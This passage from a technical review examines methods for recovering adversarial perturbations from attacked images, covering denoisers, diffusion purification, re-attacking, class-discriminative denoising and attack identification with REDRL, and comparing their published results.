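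FGSM with a limit of 8/255 reduced accuracy to 11%. Randomly deleting half of the perturbation made almost no difference, and deleting 80% raised accuracy only to 17%. Even at a limit of 1/255, deleting 80% left accuracy nearly 30 percentage points below its clean level. Niu and colleagues conclude that perturbations are highly redundant and that denoising is a weak defence.

The size of the attack explains much of this. In a linear classifier, a random 20% of an FGSM perturbation with a limit of 8/255 has about the same effect as a complete one with a limit of 1.6/255. In a separate test by Niu and colleagues, complete FGSM attacks with limits of 1/255 and 2/255 reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 16.4% and 11%. The 8/255 attack was therefore several times stronger than it needed to be, and an accuracy of 17% after deleting 80% of it is roughly what one would expect.

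This also shows that recovering most of the perturbation doesn't guarantee the right label. If a denoiser removed the same random 80%, its perturbation estimate would score well, with a cosine of about 0.89 with δ and a relative error of about 0.45, but most of the denoised images would still get the wrong label. A trained denoiser doesn't remove the perturbation from pixels at random, though, and might remove the parts that matter most to the classifier.

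Niu and colleagues also split PGD perturbations into one low-frequency band for broad patterns and three high-frequency bands for fine detail. At a limit of 8/255, deleting any single band left accuracy at or below 2%, while deleting the low band and two of the high ones raised it to 70%. This is a problem for methods that mainly discard fine detail, such as JPEG compression, which restored accuracy to only 27.1% against PGD at that limit.

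Their own defence is a separate network placed in front of the classifier. It extracts features from the image, compresses them in all four bands and rebuilds the image. It reached 53.7% in the same test, but accuracy on clean images fell from 78.9% to 70%. They argue that such compression can stop an attack even if some of the perturbation survives, because the compression alters what remains. This is reasonable for a defence, but an analyst could not find δ by subtracting the rebuilt image from the attacked one.

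### Purification with diffusion models

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, cleaned attacked images with a diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise in small steps. Their method, DiffPure, first mixes the attacked image with Gaussian noise n:

noisy image = √α · x' + √(1 − α) · n

The method then runs the model's denoising process from that point and passes the resulting image to the ordinary classifier. The value of α falls from 1 towards 0 as it adds more noise.

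Pixel values for these models usually run from −1 to 1. With α = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while an attack with a limit of 8/255 changes each value by at most about 0.06 on this scale. The noise hides the attack but leaves larger features, such as the outline of a bird, visible. The model then fills in the missing detail with plausible photographic detail. This process doesn't require knowledge of the attack or the classifier.

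Nie and colleagues chose a noise level intended to remove the attack without destroying the subject of the picture. Against AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit, DiffPure beat earlier adversarially trained classifiers by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. This was a harder test than the one Liao and colleagues used, because the attacker could compute gradients through the whole purification process.

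Recovering the perturbation is difficult because the model replaces the fine texture that the noise destroyed with generated texture. If a pixel in the attacked ptarmigan image has a value of 0.53, the original had 0.50 and the purified image has 0.44, then subtracting the purified value from the attacked one gives 0.09. Only 0.03 of that is the attack. The other 0.06 is the difference between the real feathers and the generated ones, and subtraction cannot separate it from the attack.

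Nie and colleagues' own theorem gives no assurance that the purified image x̂ will be closer to the original than the attacked image was. It states that, with high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ + C₁√(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂γ

where γ grows with the amount of noise and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The bound equals the length of the attack when there is no noise and rises from there. It is also very loose. For a CIFAR-10 image with α = 0.9, the middle term alone is about 26, while an attack with a limit of 8/255 has a length of at most 3.5 on the same scale. A large bound doesn't prove that the actual error is large.

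In Yuezhang and Wei's CIFAR-10 test, the attacks had an average length of 1.08, and the purified images were 3.64 from the originals. If purification removed each attack completely and its own errors were perpendicular to the true perturbation δ, the perturbation estimate would have a length of about 3.8 and a cosine of 0.28 with δ. The attack would account for only about 8% of the estimate's squared length. Yuezhang and Wei found that distances also rose when they replaced the attack with uniform random noise. An analyst who purified such an image would get a large perturbation estimate even though nobody had attacked it.

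The purifier produces a different image on each run because the noise differs. Averaging these images would cancel some of the invented texture, but it couldn't restore detail that the noise erased in every run.

*Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes two later methods that use the attacked image to guide the regeneration. This should keep more of the real texture, but it also pulls the result towards an image that contains the attack. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), which covers denoised smoothing with a diffusion model as the denoiser, notes that errors accumulate over many small denoising steps and leave a substantial gap between the denoised image and the clean one.

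The best recent results are still measured by label accuracy. *NADD*, from January 2026, uses more noise than earlier purifiers and reports 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255, 2.07 percentage points above the previous best. More than half of the images still got the wrong label, although some would have been misclassified without any attack. The higher accuracy doesn't imply better recovery of δ, and the extra noise by itself would tend to replace more of the original texture.

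### Attacking the image again

If an attack moved an image out of its class, a second attack might move it back. Gong and colleagues tested this idea in the strongest setting and in weaker ones, supplying the true class, the victim model and the attack's size limit.

| Method | Original labels restored | Distance from the original | Adversarial alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, limit 10/255 | 82.6% | 22.67 | 7.2% |
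| PGD, 10 steps, limit 20/255 | 96.2% | 27.63 | 6.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps, limit 20/255 | 99.8% | 27.53 | 4.8% |
| Class-discriminative denoising | 83.2% | 11.73 | 97.4% |

The attacked images were 20.60 from the originals on average, so every version of the second attack increased that distance. The methods in the first and last rows restored almost the same share of labels, but the denoiser's adversarial estimates got the attacked image's label about thirteen times as often as the other method's.

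The distances suggest that the second perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the first. If the second attack had reversed the first, the distances would have fallen. If the two perturbations were perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives the second a length of about 9.5 at the limit of 10/255 and about 18.3 at 20/255, so its length roughly doubles when the limit doubles, as expected. This is only a rough check, because the distances are averages over many images.

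The low adversarial alignment is more surprising. The adversarial estimate here is the clean image minus the second perturbation. In a linear classifier with two labels, if adding this perturbation to the attacked image raises the score for "ptarmigan", subtracting it from the clean image would lower that score by the same amount and could well produce "shower curtain". In a real network with 1,000 labels, the subtraction almost never reproduced the attacker's label. The classifier may have given some of these estimates a different wrong label, which does not count toward alignment.

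An investigator wouldn't normally know the true class or the perturbation's size limit, and Morimoto and colleagues' 2026 method needs neither. It pushes the attacked image away from its current label until the label changes. The method assumes that the image is adversarial. It works well after untargeted attacks because the nearest different label is then usually the original one.

Targeted attacks are harder to undo because the original class may no longer be the nearest. Morimoto and colleagues targeted the labels that the classifier had ranked second to fifth for the clean image. For Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, re-attacking with FGSM restored 99.7% of labels when the target had ranked second and 87.7% when it had ranked fifth. For images originally attacked with FGSM, the rate fell from 95.7% to 12.2%, while the average length of the perturbations rose from 1.06 to 9.18.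 In some failures, the image ended up in the region of a third class that lay between the wrong label and the right one. A target like "shower curtain" for a photograph of a bird would probably rank far below fifth, and the researchers did not test such targets on ImageNet.

They also made 25 copies of each attacked image, added random noise of a fixed length to each, and took the most common label. On ImageNet, with a noise length of 1, this restored 98.8% of labels after an iterative form of FGSM and 97.3% after DeepFool, but only 26.6% after LocalSearch. Random noise is almost perpendicular to δ, so a method can restore nearly every label without estimating the perturbation.

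If the boundary near an attacked image were flat, random changes would cross it at most about half the time. The much higher success rates suggest that many attacked images sit in small pockets that bulge into the region of the true class. The noise has to be the right length to move them out of these pockets. At a length of 0.01, the same method restored only 32.4% of labels after the iterative attack and 18.0% after DeepFool.

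Re-attacking can't show whether an image was attacked, since the method keeps going until the label changes and so turns a clean image into an adversarial example. Morimoto and colleagues therefore placed a detector in front of it. On CIFAR-10, the combination correctly labelled between 85.6% and 96.4% of clean images, depending on the version of the detector. These rates matched the shares of clean images that the detector let through.

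### Inferring the original label from the wrong one

A defender can sometimes guess the original label without changing the image. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) did this in *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, using the fact that an attack can turn some labels into others more often than chance would. If an attack usually turns 1s into 9s, an attacked image classified as a 9 was probably a 1.

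The method needs a collection of original images, the wrong label that the same attack produced for each, and the classifier's probabilities for the originals. For a new image with wrong label j, it scores each possible original label k as

score of k = (1/D + Σ p(k | x)) / (1 + nⱼ)

Here D is the number of labels, nⱼ is the number of images in the collection that ended up with label j, and the sum runs over the originals of those images. The label with the highest score is the best guess.

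On MNIST, this method recovered the original label for 40.15% of images attacked with untargeted FGSM, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Li and colleagues then tested it on photographs of 365 types of scene. The results for a ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Attack | Original label is the best guess | Original label is in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 18.68% | 44.48% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 16.30% | 37.70% |
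| FGSM, aimed at the least likely label | 6.04% | 18.22% |
| FGSM, aimed at a random label | 0.31% | 1.37% |

A random guess among the 364 other labels would be right 0.27% of the time, and five guesses would include the right one 1.37% of the time. A random target therefore left almost no information about the original label. An untargeted attack leaves more because it usually pushes the image into a similar category. With untargeted FGSM, the wrong label had been the classifier's second choice for 41.1% of the original images. For DeepFool, the figure was 65.79%, but it may come from very few images, since every percentage in that row of the results is a multiple of 1/38.

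Li and colleagues call an attack reversible to the extent that this kind of guessing succeeds. *Unauthorized AI cannot Recognize Me* (2018) uses the word differently, for adversarial examples that contain hidden data for restoring the original image exactly. δ can then be recovered in full, but only because the person who made the image embedded that data. Li and colleagues' method recovers no part of δ, even when its guess is right.

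An attacker can also make the original label harder to guess by requiring the classifier to be more confident in the wrong one. When Li and colleagues required untargeted FGSM to give the wrong label a probability above 0.9 on AlexNet, an older image classifier, the best guess at the original label was correct 8.29% of the time, down from 15.80%. They suggest that the attack often can't reach such high confidence in the label it would normally produce, so it produces a less predictable one.

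## Denoisers trained to preserve class information

Plain denoising closely recovers the original image's pixels, but the attack often still works. Denoised smoothing restores the label but leaves large pixel errors. Gong and colleagues designed class-discriminative denoising (CDD-RED), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, to avoid both problems. They train one network to match the original image's pixels, the classifier's output for the original, and its output for the attacked image.

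### Why plain denoising falls short

A plain denoiser learns to minimize the average absolute difference between its output and the benign image:

pixel loss = average of |D(x') − x|

For each pixel, the guess with the lowest expected absolute error is the median of the possible original values, weighted by their probability. If an FGSM attack moved a pixel by 8 steps, and the rest of the picture makes it 80% likely that the move was upward, the best guess is to subtract 8. This guess is exactly right 80% of the time and off by 16 steps otherwise, so the average error is 3.2 steps, compared with 8 if the denoiser leaves the pixel unchanged.

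That is a 60% reduction in pixel error, but it may not be enough for the classifier. In a linear classifier with weights of equal size, the wrong guesses double the attack at a fifth of the pixels, so 40% of the attack's effect remains. Removing 60% of the attack in the earlier linear example would pass the adversarial test but fail the benign one.

Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where their plain denoiser reached 71.97% adversarial alignment but only 42.80% benign alignment. The pixel loss also gives every pixel the same weight, so training doesn't favour removing the parts of the perturbation that affect the classifier most.

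### The two prediction terms

Class-discriminative denoising adds a guiding classifier f̂, an ordinary trained network whose weights stay fixed. It can be the victim model or a substitute. The guide's outputs enter the training objective through cross-entropy, which measures how badly one list of probabilities, q, matches a target list, p:

CE(q, p) = −Σ p_c log q_c

where c runs over the categories. For a given target, it is lowest when q equals p. The objective uses it twice:

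prediction loss = CE(f̂(D(x')), f̂(x)) + CE(f̂(x + x' − D(x')), f̂(x'))

total loss = pixel loss + λ · prediction loss

The first term compares the benign estimate with the benign image, and the second compares the adversarial estimate with the attacked image. The weight λ sets how much the predictions count. Neither term uses the true class, so the training images need no labels, but the denoiser also learns to preserve the guide's mistakes.

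Each term provides information the other lacks, because the same error can affect a real network differently near the clean image than near the attacked one.

The pixel loss is still necessary. Without it, a denoiser could output an image noisier than the attacked one while keeping the guidance loss low, as Liao and colleagues' logit-guided denoiser did.

### One training pair

The four-pixel image from earlier shows how the objective works. The original is x = (100, 120, 80, 60) and the attacked version is x' = (103, 116, 80, 60). Suppose the guide considers only two labels, and gives "ptarmigan" a probability of 0.9 for the original and "shower curtain" 0.9 for the attacked image. The table compares two possible estimates from the denoiser, using invented probabilities for both and λ = 0.025.

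| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign estimate | (101, 119, 80, 61) | (103, 120, 80, 60) |
| Adversarial estimate | (102, 117, 80, 59) | (100, 116, 80, 60) |
| Total pixel error | 3 steps | 3 steps |
| "Ptarmigan" for the benign estimate | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "Shower curtain" for the adversarial estimate | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Benign cross-entropy | 0.55 | 1.12 |
| Adversarial cross-entropy | 0.36 | 0.44 |
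| Pixel loss, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Prediction loss times λ | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Total loss | 0.026 | 0.042 |

The pixel loss is the same for both outputs. Output B leaves the change to the first pixel in place, which in this example is enough to keep the label "shower curtain". The prediction terms are therefore lower for output A. During training, the computer works backwards through the guide to find how each pixel of the denoiser's output affects the total loss, then adjusts the denoiser's weights to reduce that loss.

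With λ at 0.025, the pixel loss and the weighted prediction loss are of similar size. The average error in the main ImageNet test, 13.04, comes to about 0.03 per value for a 224 by 224 image, and a prediction loss of 1 would add 0.025.

### Changing the training images without destroying the attack

Researchers often train image networks on randomly altered copies of the training images, which helps the networks perform better on new images. This is harder with attacked images, because altering them may damage the perturbation that the denoiser is supposed to learn.

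Cropping is safe if it cuts the attacked and benign images in the same place. Suppose one row of a perturbation is (8, −8, 8, −8, 8, −8). Cropping one value from each end leaves (−8, 8, −8, 8), with the remaining values unchanged. Padding the image back to full size adds identical pixels to both versions, so the correct perturbation there is zero.

CutMix replaces a rectangle in one picture with the matching rectangle from another. Making the same replacement in the attacked and benign versions produces a pair that differs by the first picture's perturbation outside the rectangle and the second picture's inside it, again with the perturbation values unchanged.

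Blurring replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, each inner value of the example row becomes zero, because the positive and negative changes cancel. The two blurred pictures would then be almost identical, and the denoiser would have nothing to recover. Real perturbations do not alternate so regularly, but blurring would still weaken their finest detail.

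Gong and colleagues say they prefer spatial changes because these keep the perturbation "in a linear way". Linearity alone can't be the reason, since blurring is also linear. The important difference is that cropping and CutMix move or remove values without averaging them.

They tried rotation, translation, cropping with padding, cutout (which blanks out a rectangle) and CutMix. Only cropping with padding and CutMix improved both pixel error and prediction alignment, and combining the two worked better still. Rotation may have done worse because it usually averages neighbouring pixels, but that would not explain the result for translation, which can move an image by whole pixels without averaging.

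A transformation can change the label even if it preserves the pixel values. Cropping, for example, may cut the bird out of the picture or remove enough of the perturbation to stop the attack from working. If the attack stops working, the guide would label the cropped attacked image "ptarmigan", and the adversarial term would train the denoiser to produce an adversarial estimate with that label. The denoiser would then learn little about what makes the attack work.

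The prediction terms therefore use a transformation t only if the guide's label stays the same for both images:

F̂(t(x)) = F̂(x) and F̂(t(x')) = F̂(x')

Here F̂ is the guide's predicted label. The pixel loss keeps all the transformed pairs, because t(x) is the right target for t(x') whatever the guide predicts.

### Training on 45,000 attacks

Gong and colleagues used DnCNN, a convolutional network that other researchers had developed to remove ordinary image noise. VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, was the guide. They attacked five classifiers (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16, VGG19 and Inception v3) with three methods:

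- FGSM, with ℓ∞ limits from 1/255 to just under 20/255
- PGD, with ℓ∞ limits from 1/255 to just under 40/255
- Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, with a confidence setting from 1 to 20, which controls how far the attack pushes the image past the decision boundary

The training and validation sets together contained 3,000 successful attacks for each of the 15 combinations, with 37,500 images for training and 7,500 for validation. The test set had another 28,000 images. The strongest PGD attacks could change a pixel by almost 16% of its range, which a person would often notice, so some of the paper's results concern visible perturbations.

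The test set used the same attack methods and victim models as the training set. The main results therefore show how well the denoiser handles new images under familiar attacks, which is easier than handling an unknown attacker.

Training ran for up to 300 passes through the data. On one RTX Titan graphics card, a pass took 850 seconds for plain denoising, 1,180 for denoised smoothing and 2,098 for class-discriminative denoising, so 300 passes would take about three, four and seven days respectively. The trained denoisers all take about the same time per image because they have the same architecture.

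### Results on ImageNet

| | Plain denoising | Denoised smoothing | Class-discriminative denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
| Benign logit distance | 47.81 | 37.21 | 37.07 |
| Adversarial logit distance | 115.09 | 150.02 | 78.21 |
| Benign alignment | 42.80% | 86.64% | 85.71% |
| Adversarial alignment | 71.97% | 72.47% | 80.43% |

The version of denoised smoothing in this comparison trains on pixel error and the benign prediction term. Class-discriminative denoising has the highest adversarial alignment, about eight percentage points above either alternative. Its benign alignment is twice that of plain denoising.

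However, its reconstruction error is 40% higher than plain denoising's, and its benign alignment is slightly lower than denoised smoothing's. An analyst who only wanted the original label would have little reason to choose it over denoised smoothing.

Plain denoising therefore recovers δ more accurately as measured by Euclidean distance. Class-discriminative denoising produces perturbation estimates that are less accurate in pixels but act more like the real attack when added to the clean image. Which method is better depends on whether the analyst needs the exact pattern or its effect on a classifier.

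The benefit is clearer when one estimate has to pass both tests. The separate percentages imply that between 66% and 80% of images passed both with class-discriminative denoising, compared with 59% to 72% for denoised smoothing and 15% to 43% for plain denoising. Class-discriminative denoising probably passed both tests more often than denoised smoothing, but this isn't certain because their ranges overlap.

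On the four PGD variants mentioned earlier, class-discriminative denoising reached 93% to 95% benign alignment and at least 98.5% adversarial alignment. Denoised smoothing scored only a few points lower on both measures, but its reconstruction error was about 16.5, compared with 8.9 for class-discriminative denoising. For these attacks, the main advantage of the new method was more accurate pixel reconstruction.

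### What does the work

Gong and colleagues retrained the denoiser with individual parts changed or removed.

| Version | Reconstruction error | Benign alignment | Adversarial alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method: VGG19 guide, λ = 0.025 | 13.04 | 85.71% | 80.43% |
| No prediction terms (λ = 0) | 8.92 | 47.61% | 73.37% |
| λ = 0.0125 | 12.79 | 81.00% | 78.25% |
| λ = 0.05 | 14.85 | 85.56% | 79.94% |
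| ResNet50 guide | 12.84 | 84.33% | 79.94% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 guide | 10.09 | 57.88% | 71.02% |
| Prediction terms use untransformed images only | 13.50 | 84.04% | 79.99% |
| Prediction terms use all transformed images | 15.52 | 83.64% | 75.92% |

The prediction terms matter most. Without them, benign alignment falls by 38 percentage points and adversarial alignment by 7, while reconstruction error falls by almost a third. Half the usual weight still produces most of the gain in benign alignment and most of the extra pixel error, while doubling the usual weight only adds error.

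Transforming the training images helps much less. Training on transformed images without the prediction terms improves on plain denoising by 0.4 in reconstruction error, 4.8 points in benign alignment and 1.4 points in adversarial alignment.

Filtering is useful mainly because unfiltered transformations do harm. When the prediction terms used every transformed image, adversarial alignment was 4.5 points lower than in the full method, and also lower than when those terms used no transformed images. Filtered transformations were only slightly better than none. Gong and colleagues report one result per version and no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

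Replacing VGG19 with ResNet50 as the guide changed little, so the method doesn't depend on one particular classifier. This is encouraging for an analyst who has to use a substitute model. But both guides were also among the five victim models, so the comparison doesn't show how well a guide unlike any of the victims would work.

The adversarially trained guide did much worse. Gong and colleagues suggest that such networks are less accurate on ordinary images and so provide poorer information about classes. It seems at least as likely that an attack left in the image barely increases the prediction loss, because adversarial training teaches a network to give nearly the same output with or without a perturbation. The denoiser would then learn mainly from the pixel loss. This fits the results, since reconstruction error and benign alignment both moved much closer to those of the version without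 prediction terms. A good guide for recovery may therefore need to be a classifier that attacks can easily fool.

Gong and colleagues did not train their method with only the benign term or only the adversarial one, though the comparison would be informative. Denoised smoothing is the closest to a benign-only version, and its adversarial alignment is eight points lower than theirs, which suggests that the adversarial term helps. But its reconstruction error is also much larger, so the two denoisers differ in more than that term.

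### Whether recovered perturbations fool other classifiers

Attacks made for one classifier often work on others, so a good estimate of the perturbation should too. Gong and colleagues recovered perturbations from PGD attacks on ResNet50 and tested them on four other classifiers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Classifier | Plain denoising | Denoised smoothing | Class-discriminative denoising |
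|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 66.5% | 70.5% | 77.5% |
| VGG16 | 71.5% | 74.0% | 81.0% |
| VGG19 | 71.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Inception v3 | 86.0% | 85.5% | 90.0% |

Class-discriminative denoising has the highest rate on every classifier. VGG19 guided its training, but its advantage over plain denoising is larger on ResNet18 (11 points) than on VGG19 (8.5 points), which makes it less likely that the denoiser learned to add patterns that fool VGG19 in particular. Error size doesn't explain the ranking, because denoised smoothing makes the largest errors but does no better than plain denoising on two of the four classifiers.

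The test is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because Gong and colleagues give no success rate for the true perturbations. If the original attacks fooled ResNet18 only 60% of the time, estimates that fooled it 77.5% of the time would be stronger attacks but worse copies. They also give no rate for random noise of the same size, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the image at all. The training set also included attacks on all four classifiers.

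### Predicting the perturbation directly

A network can also output the perturbation itself. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a DnCNN to do this in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* Several of them had worked on class-discriminative denoising, so this continues the same group's work and is not an independent test.

The change of output makes no difference to the pixel loss. If the network returns an estimate g(x') and the benign estimate is x' − g(x'), both have the same absolute error. The real change is in the other part of the objective. Yao and colleagues replaced the two prediction terms with a second network that tries to infer the design of the victim model from the estimated perturbation. They trained the two networks together:

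total loss = average of |g(x') − δ| + error in identifying the victim model's design

This encourages the first network to keep whatever distinguishes one victim model from another, which may differ from whatever fools a classifier.

The second network's accuracy indirectly measures how much information the estimates preserve. The following results are for ℓ2-limited PGD attacks on Tiny ImageNet. The network had to identify three properties of the victim model, each with three options, so guessing would get each property right about 33% of the time.

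| ℓ2 limit | From the attacked image | From the estimated perturbation | From the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35.55% | 35.68% | 99.68% |
| 0.5 | 35.52% | 54.56% | 99.71% |
| 0.75 | 35.56% | 81.33% | 99.71% |
| 1 | 43.48% | 88.81% | 99.64% |

Even at the lowest ℓ2 limit, 0.25, the true perturbations contained almost all the necessary information, but the estimates were useless. Tiny ImageNet pictures have 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, so this limit allows a typical change of only about 0.6 of a brightness step per value. At a limit of 1, the typical change is about 2.3 steps, and the estimates preserved most of the information. The faintest attacks therefore seem much harder to recover.

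In *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2025) also trained a network to output a change to the image, but for a different task. The victim models locate the altered parts of a photograph, and the attacker adds a perturbation to hide the alteration. The network's output is meant to cancel that perturbation. The network combines a pretrained image encoder with a decoder that restores fine detail.

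Peng and colleagues trained their denoiser to match the victim model's features and outputs instead of pixels. They plotted 500 pairs of attacked and unattacked images, and the two groups looked nearly identical by pixel values but separated clearly by the model's internal features. The first stage of training therefore matches features from the model's middle layers. The second matches the model's final output for the unattacked image, even when that output is wrong, just as class-discriminative denoising preserves the guide's mistakes. The second stage also trains on unattacked images, so that the network learns not to change the model's output for them.

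They trained the network only on FGSM attacks with a limit of 3/255 but tested it on six methods. For one victim model, attacks had reduced accuracy to between 2.6% and 24.3% of its normal level, and the network restored it to between 94.7% and 99.7%. This is impressive as a defence, but it isn't evidence that the network recovered the perturbations. On one set of images, another victim model's accuracy was 102.4% of its normal level after FGSM and correction. Removing the attack exactly would have given 100%, so the network must have changed the images in other ways that happened to help.

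*Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021) is an earlier example of feature matching. It describes a denoiser trained to match the features that support each class, and a second network that scores how real the restored texture looks. The second network should improve the look of the image, but realistic texture can still differ from the original.

### Generative successors

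Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure use models trained without attacked images. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes a diffusion model on pairs of attacked and clean images, which brings it closer to a trained denoiser. During training, the model learns to recover the clean image from an attacked one with added Gaussian noise. The noisy image contains the whole attack, and the intermediate targets contain less and less of it.

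This method also uses a classifier, but to create the training attacks. At each step, Li and colleagues compute a perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel the purified image, then train the diffusion model to remove it. On CIFAR-10, the method averaged 53.5% accuracy across three types of attack, compared with 49.1% for DiffPure. When they computed the training attacks without the classifier, the average fell to 50.1%, so most of the gain depended on class information.

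They also prove a bound on the distance between the purified and clean images. For purification in a single step,

average of ‖x̂ − x‖₂² ≤ C · (training loss)

where x̂ is the purified image and C depends on the amount of added noise. A loss of zero would therefore mean perfect recovery, whereas DiffPure's bound is never smaller than the attack itself. But the loss can't reach zero for ordinary photographs, because the added noise destroys detail and several different originals could have produced the same noisy image. The theorem gives a reason to train on attacked images, but no assurance that subtracting the result from x' will give δ.

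*DBLP* (2025), another purifier, runs a similar process faster, on a compressed representation of the image, and uses edge maps to preserve outlines. As with other methods that rebuild the image, subtracting its output from x' is an unreliable way to find δ. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) purifies images with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. In an ImageNet example, the perturbation interfered with the purifier itself by causing the autoencoder to rely on the wrong visible patches.

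A few newer papers do compare pixels. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports pixel error and structural similarity alongside accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its method breaks each image into a compact set of smaller arrays and rebuilds it from them. The method was worse than an earlier one of this kind at reproducing clean images but much better at removing attacks. The paper also compares the rebuilt attacked image with the rebuilt clean one, but a method could do well on that by blurring both in the same way. Comparing the rebuilt attacked image with the original clean image is therefore more relevant to recovery.

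*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) comes closer to scoring the perturbation itself. Its network uses a learned dictionary to reconstruct both the clean image and the perturbation. The recovered perturbation was closer to the true one for attacks on that same network than for random noise or attacks made on other models. This result compares kinds of perturbation within one method, so it doesn't show whether the method recovers δ more accurately than class-discriminative denoising.

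## Identifying the attack from the recovered perturbation

An estimate of the perturbation can be wrong at many pixels and still contain enough information to identify the attack. An investigator may only want to know which algorithm produced the attack, or which classifier the attacker used to compute it. Identification also tests recovery without relying on pixel distance or the victim model's predictions. If a second network, the recognizer, classifies the attack about as accurately from the estimate as from the true perturbation, the estimate has probably kept the features that distinguish attacks.

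Those features need not include the part of the perturbation that fools the classifier. An FGSM attack with a limit of 8/255 moves nearly every pixel value by exactly eight steps. An estimate with the right sizes but random signs would be almost perpendicular to δ and would typically have little effect on the classifier, yet a recognizer could still identify both the algorithm and the size limit from it. Successful identification is therefore evidence that some trace of the attack survived, but it doesn't measure how much.

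Most of these experiments compare how well a recognizer identifies the attack from the attacked image (the baseline), the true perturbation (the target), and the estimated perturbation. Results with the estimate usually fall between the other two. The estimate helps by removing most of the photograph, in which real recognizers have trouble finding a faint pattern. It is computed from the attacked image, so it can't contain information that the image lacks, and a perfect recognizer would do just as well without it.

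### How REDRL works

Souri and colleagues designed REDRL (Reverse Engineering of Deceptions via Residual Learning) to identify the attack from the attacked image alone. It classifies each image as unattacked or as the product of one of five attacks: PGD, DeepFool, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW), or a faint patch. A reconstruction network, G, estimates the clean image from the attacked image x', and the residual x' − G(x') is the estimate of the perturbation. A standard ResNet18 then identifies the attack from the residual and the attacked image together.

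The design of G comes from research on increasing image resolution. Souri and colleagues left out skip connections, the extra links in Liao and colleagues' U-net, because those links could carry the perturbation straight to the output.

They trained G and the recognizer together with four losses:

- The pixel loss is the sum of absolute differences between G(x') and the clean image x.
- The feature loss is the Euclidean distance between the two images in the third block of a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet.
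- The classification loss is −log p, where p is the probability that an ordinary classifier, with its weights fixed, gives G(x') for the label it assigned to x.
- The attack-recognition loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the recognizer gives the correct attack.

total loss = recognition + 0.01 · pixel + 0.1 · feature + 1.0 · classification

The pixel, feature and classification losses all move G's output towards the clean image, much as in class-discriminative denoising. REDRL has no loss term for the adversarial estimate, so training does not directly reward a residual that would fool a classifier.

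Gradients from the recognition loss pass through the recognizer into G, so G also learns to produce residuals that are easy to classify by attack. Souri and colleagues intended this, but it makes recognition a less independent test of recovery, because the residual can encode the attack's label while matching δ less closely.

Suppose G can detect faint signs of DeepFool. Whenever it does, it could add a checkerboard of one brightness step to the residual, and the recognizer could learn that a checkerboard means DeepFool. If this raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9, the recognition loss would fall by 0.41. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one step would raise the pixel loss by at most 12, which adds only 0.12 to the total loss after weighting. The feature and classification losses might rise too, but a faint pattern need not affect them much. Training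 could therefore favour the checkerboard even though the attack did not produce it.

### REDRL's results

The first table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images for which the recognizer identified the correct attack. In the last two columns, the recognizer also received the attacked image.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Image alone | True perturbation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 100% | 100% |
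| PGD | 73.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DeepFool | 56.2% | 99.9% | 97.4% |
| CW, ℓ2 | 73.4% | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| CW, ℓ∞ | 33.4% | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Patch | 58.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| All images | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |

The same test on Tiny ImageNet gave these results.

| Attack on Tiny ImageNet | Image alone | True perturbation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| PGD | 88.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
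| DeepFool | 53.2% | 64.0% | 75.3% |
| CW, ℓ2 | 28.0% | 96.4% | 66.3% |
| CW, ℓ∞ | 24.2% | 92.7% | 57.7% |
| Patch | 73.8% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| All images | 59.4% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the estimated perturbations were as useful overall as the true ones for identifying the attack. On Tiny ImageNet, they closed about 72% of the gap between using the attacked image and using the true perturbation. Including unattacked images slightly inflates the results for true perturbations, because an unattacked image's true perturbation is zero everywhere, which any recognizer can learn to spot.

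Most of the shortfall on Tiny ImageNet comes from the two CW attacks. Souri and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers being less accurate on that dataset, which would make the classification loss less useful for training G. The size of the perturbations may matter too. DeepFool and the ℓ2 attack search for very small ones, which are harder to separate from Tiny ImageNet's more varied textures.

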